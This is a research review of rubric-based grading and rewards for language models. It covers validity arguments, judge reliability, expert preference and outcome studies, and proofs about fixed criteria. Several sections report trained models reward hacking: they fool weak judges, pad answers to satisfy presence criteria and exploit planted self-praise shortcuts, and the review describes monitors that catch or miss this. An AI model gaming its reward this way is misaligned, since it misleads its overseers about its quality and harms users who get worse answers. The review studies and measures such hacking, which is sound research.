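A detection rate depends on the mix of faults researchers planted. Suppose a rubric catches 80% of treatment errors and 10% of dosage errors. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 45%. If nine out of ten errors in real use concern doses, the rubric will catch only 17% of all errors. Even within one category, planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors are less representative than those models make unprompted.

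Yang and colleagues try to narrow this gap by deriving their planted defects from real ones. A language model compared the better and worse responses to 1,000 tasks, described what was wrong with the worse ones, and turned the recurring problems into 201 reusable instructions for damaging a response. For a new task, their method, Mubric, applies the relevant instructions to a good response and checks that each change made it worse. If neither the total score nor any criterion's score drops enough, Mubric revises the rubric and keeps the revision only if it penalises the same defects more heavily.

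On 703 tasks with known preferences, the resulting rubrics picked the better response 57.27% of the time, compared with 49.78% for the best existing method. The response pairs were natural, so the gain suggests that planted defects can help produce rubrics that detect real ones. But 57% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the 201 instructions cover only defects that a language model could recognise and describe.

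Adding criteria for known errors has a similar limit, because the new criteria can also reject sound answers. When Farrow and colleagues added such criteria to part of HealthBench, they caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But the criteria also frequently flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after the judge's training data ended.

The two RIFT studies give another reason for caution. Planting hackable criteria lowered the content validity ratio more than planting any other fault. But when Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their definitions and asked it to diagnose 50 natural rubrics, it correctly identified none of those that experts had labelled hackable. The methods differed and there were probably few such rubrics, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a rubric in which half the criteria have become keyword checks is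 much easier to diagnose than one with a single subtle loophole.

None of these studies measured the same auditor's detection rate on matched planted and natural faults, which the correction formula would need. Unforeseen faults can't be compared this way in advance, because someone has to think of a fault before planting it. For example, three reviewers per problem missed the SWE-bench tests that required an unstated function name.

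## Comparing rubric scores with expert preference and real outcomes

A rubric that catches every planted fault may still fail to measure what its users care about. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they could not observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check their tests. They came to ask whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a test's scores.

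### Validity as an argument

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers validate an inference from a test's scores, not the test itself. When no outside standard fully defines a quality, researchers can check whether the scores relate to other things as theory predicts. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before an exam and should not simply track reading ability.

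Samuel Messick later described two general threats to such an inference. A test may leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, as when a medical rubric never mentions drug interactions. Its scores may also depend on something irrelevant, as when a rubric rewards length for its own sake.

Michael Kane turned validation into a procedure, which is to write down every inference between a performance and a decision, then look for evidence for each. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, adopts this approach. Suppose a hospital wants to use rubrics like the one for the haemophilia patient to choose which models may advise its clinicians. Its argument would need four inferences:

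| Inference | What the hospital must show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The points reflect how good the advice is | Doctors check the criteria, weights and verdicts |
| Generalisation | Other emergency questions, judges and runs would give similar scores | Repeated scoring with new questions and judges |
| Extrapolation | Models with higher scores give better advice in the hospital | Blind expert review of real consultations, or patient outcomes |
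| Decision | Approving models above the cut-off does more good than harm | Error rates near the cut-off and the harm from each error |

A failure at any point breaks the argument. Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench rubrics often gave the same score to an answer with a planted clinical error. This counts against the scoring inference, and agreement between judges cannot make up for it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) test another part of scoring in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* by measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict its own criteria explain.

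Unlike a proof, a validity argument can fail when new evidence arrives. Its advantage over an ad hoc audit is that anyone can see which inference lacks evidence. For example, the Claw-Eval auditors' three questions all concern scoring, so even perfect results would not show whether agents with higher scores do better work for real clients.

The case for rubric-based model judges also depends on how they are used. German law does not allow an examiner to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, or to penalise the same error twice. A rubric based on a single sample solution might do both. Nagl concludes that current evidence supports rubric-based model judges for student feedback and benchmarks, but only as assistants to an examiner when the grade counts.

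### Consistent judges can be wrong

Educational researchers have studied the generalisation inference most. Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies and found that rubrics can make grading more reliable, especially when they are analytic, task-specific and come with examples or training for graders. They did not find that using a rubric makes judgments valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* likewise reports that graders using rubrics tend to interpret students' work fairly similarly, and calls for more attention to validity.

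Grading without a rubric can be very inconsistent. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Averaging several graders' scores improves reliability, which in a 1968 study of 17 American law professors rose from 0.58 for one professor's grades to 0.96 for the average of all 17. But averaging does not remove biases that graders share, and Nagl cites evidence that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

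Model judges can be even more consistent and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them on choosing the better of two responses. They gave most of the judges the same pairs several times, in both orders. The table shows four judges' results on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. Test–retest reliability is 1 if a judge always repeats its verdict.

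| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Verdicts that changed when the order was swapped | Agreement with correct labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge but one of the least accurate. A judge can be perfectly repeatable without being accurate, for example by always picking whichever response comes first. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning where they could, so some of these models might do better in normal use.

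A judge's ranking also depends on the standard used. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences on another benchmark, MT-Bench, and twentieth at matching correct answers on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench ranking is imprecise because the judges' kappas were close together, between 0.376 and 0.511, but a judge that matched preferences well did not necessarily match correct answers well.

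Different judges can also make the same mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to count false claims by AI agents working in a team. It counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's error. Three capable judges reproduced the problem under the same scoring method, because it checked for conflicts with the facts rather than for false claims by the agent. The error was also more common under one experimental condition, which biased the comparison.

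Some reliability statistics reveal little about the judge. KR-20 measures how far responses that meet some criteria also tend to meet the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for labels with no errors. A perfect judge would therefore have got almost the same figure as Haiku, so 0.52 is not evidence of a mediocre judge.

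Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) check a judge's consistency first, then its agreement with people. Rescaling a judge's scores can help only if the judge measures the right thing but on a different scale.

### Can criteria capture expert judgment?

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that preset criteria themselves can distort grades. Judging each criterion separately does not capture how an expert weighs many qualities together, even though it seems to make grading more open and objective. A marker may find an essay brilliant even though it does only moderately well on each criterion, or may notice that its greatest strength is not on the list. Sadler concluded that holistic appraisal deserved more investigation.

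Panadero and Jonsson (2020) reviewed 27 publications and replied to such objections in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*. With few exceptions, they found that the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many critics assumed that teachers use rubrics only for grading, but teachers also use them to help students improve.

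This is a fair reply to claims that rubrics usually do harm. It is weaker against Sadler's conceptual point, because a lack of evidence for a fault doesn't show that the fault is absent. If Sadler is right, though, experts should recognise differences in quality that a rubric misses, and that can be tested.

### Lawyers' rubric scores and preferences

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief or explaining a merger's effect on employees' shares. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 produced work at three intended quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Lawyers either scored one output from each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the three outputs in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

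| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per assessment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The gap in individual comparisons is much smaller than the gap in correlations, because the correlations pool the lawyers' judgments on each task. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels. If each independently chose the intended winner 66.9% of the time, a majority would choose it about 93% of the time. Adding lawyers improves accuracy less when a rubric leaves out the relevant differences, since they all apply the same criteria. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

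The intended order of the outputs came from their prompts, which instructed Claude to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the resulting differences realistic. GPT-5.4 then compared outputs in pairs and preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 cases, and good to intermediate in 67.

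This design favours pairwise comparison in some ways. The check with GPT-5.4 had already confirmed that pairwise judgment could separate the levels, while the rubrics came from an existing benchmark and were not written to measure these six qualities. But Yang and colleagues avoided other ways of producing the outputs that gave up to 90% agreement, because these might have made the comparisons too easy.

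Length is a more serious problem. The output from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so always choosing the longer output would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes the general danger that a judge can match the labels without recognising quality if the way an item was made determines both its label and its surface form.

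To test the effect of length, Yang's team generated new, longer versions of the lower-quality outputs and asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. Their preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, and the lawyers would prefer the excellent output 57.0% of the time when lengths are equal. The drop doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and the rewritten outputs may have improved in other ways.

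The results are good evidence that these rubrics rank similar drafts poorly. They are weaker evidence for Sadler's broader claim, because rubrics designed around the six qualities might have done better, and part of what the lawyers noticed may have been length.

Rubrics also made one of the faults easier to find. When GPT-5.4 applied them, penalties cancelled out the extra points that better outputs earned, and removing the penalties brought the scores much closer to the intended order. A preference alone would not have revealed the problem with the penalties. Nagl similarly defends rubrics because a student can contest a verdict on a stated criterion.

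### Which criteria predicted a sale

Another way to test a rubric is to measure how strongly its scores relate to later outcomes, which psychologists call criterion validity. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 rated sales conversations from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions.

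In a pilot with 14 conversations, the three that led to a sale scored lower on average (2.48) than the 11 that did not (2.70). But human agents made all three sales, and an AI agent handled ten of the 11 failures. The AI scored well on remembering what customers had told it but badly on pacing, often pressing on after the customer had refused. The pilot couldn't separate the effect of quality from the difference between human and AI agents.

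The main study used only human agents, with 25 conversations that led to a payment and 35 that did not.

| Dimension | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out the customer's needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

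Only two of the seven dimensions, finding out needs and pacing, remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. Pacing still predicted sales after the team controlled for conversation length. Raising pacing's weight from 20% to 40%, removing the memory dimension and adjusting the other weights increased the total score's correlation to 0.351, still no higher than pacing's alone.

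The sample is too small to rank the dimensions with confidence. The approximate 95% intervals for the correlations overlap, running from 0.13 to 0.57 for finding out needs and from −0.24 to 0.28 for memory. The team drew the successful conversations from a pool of 170 "golden" examples and the unsuccessful ones from general records. If the team chose the golden examples even partly for quality, the correlations are too high.

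Cause and effect are also uncertain, because a parent who already wants to subscribe raises fewer objections, which can make the agent's pacing look better. The platform later raised its AI agent's average pacing score from 1.60 to 2.70, but Chen and colleagues did not run a randomised trial to see whether sales rose.

### Outcomes are proxies too

Parents on the platform want a partner for their child, and a sale is only a proxy for that. Chen and colleagues report that half of the golden conversations showed a loss of trust after the purchase and 43% mentioned a refund. The human agents routinely claimed scarcity to create urgency, and some buyers were elderly parents who bought impulsively late at night. A rubric tuned to predict sales could reward that pressure. Memory might also matter more to finding a suitable partner than to closing a sale.

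Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment improves a laboratory measurement but leaves patients worse off. In law, Yang and colleagues rejected court victories as a measure of a brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. A haemophilia patient's recovery also depends on how severe the bleeding is and what the clinician does with a model's advice, so a hospital might need many patients to detect a difference between two models.

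Many tasks have no recorded outcome. For example, a memo about when a contract's warrants expire may sit in a file for years without anyone disputing the warrants. The only way to check a rubric for that memo may be to ask other lawyers, but in *JudgmentBench* a lawyer's preference matched the majority of the others only 66.2% of the time.

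## Training a model against the rubric

Comparing a rubric's scores with lawyers' preferences or sales figures tests the rubric on work that already exists. During training, the model produces new work and training reinforces whatever scores well, so a rubric that passes those tests can still fail as a reward.

### Why training finds faults that audits miss

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that earns an undeserved high score. An auditor who reads 180 random responses has an 84% chance of not seeing it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical training run that generates about a million responses (12,519 prompts, 16 responses to each, five passes through the data). At the same rate, the trick would appear about a thousand times in that run, and it would become more common as training favoured responses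 that score above the average for their prompt.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from theory, that over-optimisation depends mainly on errors among the highest-scoring responses, where a reward fails to distinguish excellent responses from very good ones. An untrained model seldom writes such responses, so an audit of its output provides little evidence about them.

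### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had no influence on training but marked responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's comes from the judges.

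To measure hacking, the team compared the training judge's verdicts on 300 test prompts every 25 steps. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here, w is a criterion's weight. N_t is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at step t but did not 25 steps earlier, and J_t is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

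| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o mini gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on the untrained model's medical responses. This audit figure covers all verdicts, while the exploitation rate covers only new credits, so the two aren't directly comparable. But someone relying on the audit figure would have had no warning that the panel would eventually judge most of the new credits wrong.

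The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because random variation in the judge's verdicts also produces new credits. Some of these will be wrong even if the model has not learned to exploit the rubric.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed a similar pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training against the weak judge raised the score to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained against the strong judge scored 0.316 at step 450. The panel gave higher scores to models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but their exploitation rates rose about as much as the smaller model's.

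The panel can also be wrong, although Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates conservative because they count a credit as wrong only when every panel member rejects it. They compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. It therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. GPT-4o mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5.

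### How responses fooled the judges

A language model sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

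The rubric partly causes some of these errors. RIFT, the list of rubric faults, counts combining several requirements in one item as a fault. A judge can easily check one requirement in such an item and overlook another. Splitting these items might prevent some of the errors without changing the judge.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a judge crediting a response for something it doesn't do. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

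To test how often this happens, they took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o mini still credited 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4 mini credited 69.8%. When they deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some responses may never have contained the required content, so there would have been nothing to delete and the original credit would already have been wrong.

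Wrongly awarded credit can reverse what the model learns from a response. Suppose eight responses average 0.50 and one of them scores 0.45. Training makes that response less likely because it scored below average. If the judge wrongly adds 0.10, the response scores 0.55 against a new average of about 0.51, and training makes it more likely.

Deterministic code would avoid this kind of error for criteria that a program can check. For other criteria, Fan and Yoon have the judge give separate scores for whether the response meets the criterion, contains the required content and supports it, and they count only the lowest.

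### Hacking the rubric instead of the judge

A perfect judge would stop a model from exploiting the judge's errors to earn credit for criteria it hasn't met, but the model could still exploit the rubric by meeting every criterion with a bad answer. Mahmoud's team calls the first problem verifier failure and the second a limitation of the rubric's design.

To look for rubric hacking, the team compared responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the judges were the same, their general ability can't explain the reversal.

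The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

For this comparison, judges were told to consider conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, whose responses were about a third as long. Without this instruction, judges might have preferred the untrained model less often.

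The proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly reward what a response contains. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. Rubric writers can more easily list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

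The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As responses met more presence criteria, they made more claims of every kind, so the number of false claims rose even though their proportion barely changed.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud's team acknowledges. They did not train another model on a rubric with more weight on avoiding errors, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also trained each configuration only once, and their reference judges are models that may miss the same problems as the training judges.

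*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports medical training runs with three random seeds, in which the reward was a weighted sum of criteria. Scores rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria that training had not used. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", one trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

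The paper attributes the fall to summing the criteria, which lets a model offset a missed emergency referral with easy points for advice nobody requested. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together, without changing their wording, raised the physician-criteria score from 26.0 to 34.9. Giving one mark for the whole rubric raised it to 36.7. Making responses 42% shorter instead raised it only to 27.1. Aggregation therefore contributed to the fall, but these changes recovered less than two-fifths of it, so missing criteria could still explain part of the rest.

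The harm also depends on the task. In the same experiments, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical responses in most pairs but almost always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing. A rubric that encourages a model to add material may do less harm on tasks where a fuller answer is better.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges throughout training costs too much for many developers. Mahmoud's team therefore tested a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. The idea is to show the model the rubric, have it write responses, and then check how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric:

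$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here x is the question, C is the rubric, and y is a response written with the rubric in view. ℓ is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, the fragments of text a model produces one at a time. If the average is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap nearer zero means the model has learned to answer as it would if it could read the rubric.

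This can reveal hacking because the responses written with the rubric in view stayed good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while ordinary responses never exceeded 0.38. As the model increasingly used tricks that fooled only the training judge, it became less likely to write these better responses, and the gap stopped closing.

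In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly to the end, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

The gap can show that a model is hacking the judge, but it doesn't always reveal hacking of the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A model given a flawed rubric will write responses that share its flaws, and the gap narrows as the trained model's responses become more like them.

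### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows when hacking begins or which fault caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting a fault in the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, uses one judge for the normal rubric score and another to detect a chosen shortcut, such as praising one's own answer. Each response earns

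$$\text{reward}=\text{rubric score}+0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the response contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. The average bonus shows how much the model exploits the planted bias. An average of 0.1, for example, means that the detector found the shortcut in a fifth of responses.

The team dates the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the shortcut's frequency among top-scoring responses pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, trained on HealthBench or on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the shortcut in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut was more common in good responses.

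| Planted preference | Training data | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| A set format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Polite closing phrases | VerInstruct | Never | – |
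| A set format | HealthBench | Never | – |

Hacking tended to start earlier when good responses already used the shortcut, perhaps because training reinforced both together. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when they changed the size of the bonus. The damage also varied. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while rewarding self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

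CHERRL can also test methods for detecting hacking. The team gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from the six runs with hacking, but hid the bonus. The better version of the agent estimated when hacking began, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined a fixed sample of steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

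The planted biases are simpler than most natural ones, and the normal rubric score is only a proxy for a response's true quality. When two of the authors rescored responses from 24 training steps, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Changing the criteria at every step

If a model hacks a rubric because it sees the same criteria thousands of times, varying the criteria might help. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A template that satisfies "well organised" then earns points only when that criterion is included, while a response that is better in many ways still scores well with most selections of criteria.

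The team trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on benchmarks with different prompts and rubrics. In the medical run without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising, to 72%. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600.

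| Domain | Criteria dropped | Claude's score | Gap between the judges, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 28.2% | 40.3 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| Science | About 30% | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. The best medical scores were almost the same with and without it (31.5% and 31.2%), so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from using it. In science, Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it.

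The medical gains could also be chance. The team repeated only one setting, 50% dropout with a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine. With criteria dropped independently, two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The two repeats differ by 3.1 points, which is more than the 1.9-point gain in the table. The science gain is more convincing because it is larger and because dropout also raised Claude's science score for both smaller models.

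Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If 50% dropout drops criteria independently, it removes both of the paracetamol criteria that require the same warning only about a quarter of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that drops criteria with similar wording as a group, would remove both about half the time. The team reports that it beat ordinary dropout in every comparison, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain compares the later run of each method in the setting with repeated runs. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout did worse, scoring 25.1% against 26.2% for ordinary dropout.

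Dropout also can't add a criterion the rubric is missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues more generally that such methods don't fix defects in the rubric itself, and proposes fixing them before training.

### What surviving a training run shows

If a model trains against a rubric and its real quality keeps improving, this shows only that one optimiser at one strength didn't exploit the rubric, which may be weak evidence that the rubric is good. In the two CHERRL runs without hacking, the reward contained the same kind of fault as in the other runs, with a bonus worth half of the maximum rubric score, but the model didn't find it. The team suspects that the shortcuts were too rare in those tasks and that longer training might have uncovered them. Both cases of self-praise would also have been missed if training had stopped at step 400.

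A weak optimiser can make almost any rubric look safe from hacking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty for departing from the original model restored the score on the physicians' criteria, but only because the model had nearly stopped learning. No number of training runs can cover every possible optimiser, so ruling out hacking by all of them would require a theorem about the reward.

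A successful run is still useful evidence for a developer who plans to train a similar model in a similar way. To judge how far the result applies, that developer needs to know the model, the judge, the number of training steps and how strongly training held the model to its starting point. They also need to know how quality was measured. For example, Mahmoud's medical run with the strong judge would pass on exploitation rate, which showed no upward trend, but fail on the comparison without a rubric.

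## What mathematical proofs establish about rubrics

Several papers on rubrics now include theorems, which hold in every case that meets their assumptions, whereas a training run tests a rubric against only one optimiser. These theorems all treat the true quality of a response as a number, whether or not anyone can measure it. This makes proofs possible, but it also means that the proofs can't identify the quality a particular user wants.

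### A true reward that no weighting can track

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, proved a negative result about fixed rubrics. Take any finite list of criteria c₁ to cₙ, each of which assigns a number to every pair of question and response. Then some "true reward" R varies between responses but has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the criteria. Even with the best weights α and the best constant β, the rubric predicts R no better than guessing R's average every time:

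$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

In a hypothetical example, a model gives four equally likely answers to a question about pain relief, and the rubric has two criteria, naming a drug and giving a dose. An answer that does both is good, and one that does neither but sends the patient to a pharmacist is equally good. An answer that does only one is dangerous.

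| Answer | Names a drug | Gives a dose | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dose only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Refers the patient to a pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One of the two answers that name a drug is good, and so is one of the two that don't, so the drug criterion alone doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. The same is true of the dose criterion. With weights a and b, the four answers score a + b, a, b and 0. The covariance of these scores with the true reward is (a + b − a − b + 0)/4, which is zero for any weights.

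For equally likely responses, the proof treats each criterion as a vector with one number per response, in a space with one dimension per response. The n criteria and the constant span at most n + 1 of those dimensions. If any dimensions are left over, some nonzero reward vector is at right angles to the criteria and the constant, so that reward has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the criteria.

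The argument requires enough different responses. Suppose the rubric's author adds a third criterion, that the answer gives both the drug and the dose or neither. The three criteria and the constant now span all four dimensions, so any reward that varies between these four answers is a weighted sum of the criteria and the constant. But a language model can write far more answers than any rubric has criteria, so in practice there are nearly always enough.

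The theorem also covers only weighted sums. A formula based on whether the first two verdicts were equal would have recovered the true reward without a third criterion. However, a simple variation on the proof shows that any formula can fail. If two equally likely responses get the same verdict on every criterion, any formula must give them the same score. A reward of 1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest is then uncorrelated with the score. Medical rubrics fail in a similar way when they give the same score to an answer and to a copy with the wrong dose.

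None of this shows that actual quality is such a reward, though it nearly would be if quality were random. For m equally likely responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, the best weighting of n criteria explains on average n/(m − 1) of the variation in reward, or 0.1% for ten criteria and 10,001 responses. But people don't choose criteria at random. For example, a physician adds a criterion about calling for help because patients die when nobody calls.

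In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues read the theorem more strongly, writing that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero, however carefully it is designed. The theorem contains no probabilities over tasks or rewards, so it can't support this claim. They also cite it as a reason to prefer rubrics to single-number reward models, although the theorem is about finite lists of criteria, which is what rubrics are. Gupta and colleagues more cautiously present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform poorly in practice.

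### Rubrics written for each task

CARMO generates new criteria for each question, on the grounds that a rubric for factual consistency could be useless or harmful for judging a story. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that this avoids the negative result. Their informal argument assumes the difficult part, that the system will find criteria that correlate with the new reward.

The theorem still applies to rubrics written per task, because each question's rubric is a finite list of criteria applied to a huge number of possible answers. The theorem also applies to the system as a whole. Once the developers have fixed the criteria generator, the judge and the weights, the system assigns one number to each pair of question and answer. The system therefore counts as a single criterion, and some reward is uncorrelated with it.

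Writing rubrics per task can still help, because the theorem shows only that each rubric has some reward unfavourable to it, not that one reward is unfavourable to every rubric. For any particular reward, the reward itself is a perfect criterion, and whoever writes the rubric can get closer to it by knowing more about what the user wants. Whether a language model knows enough is an empirical question. CARMO's 2.1% improvement on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, is modest evidence that it sometimes does.

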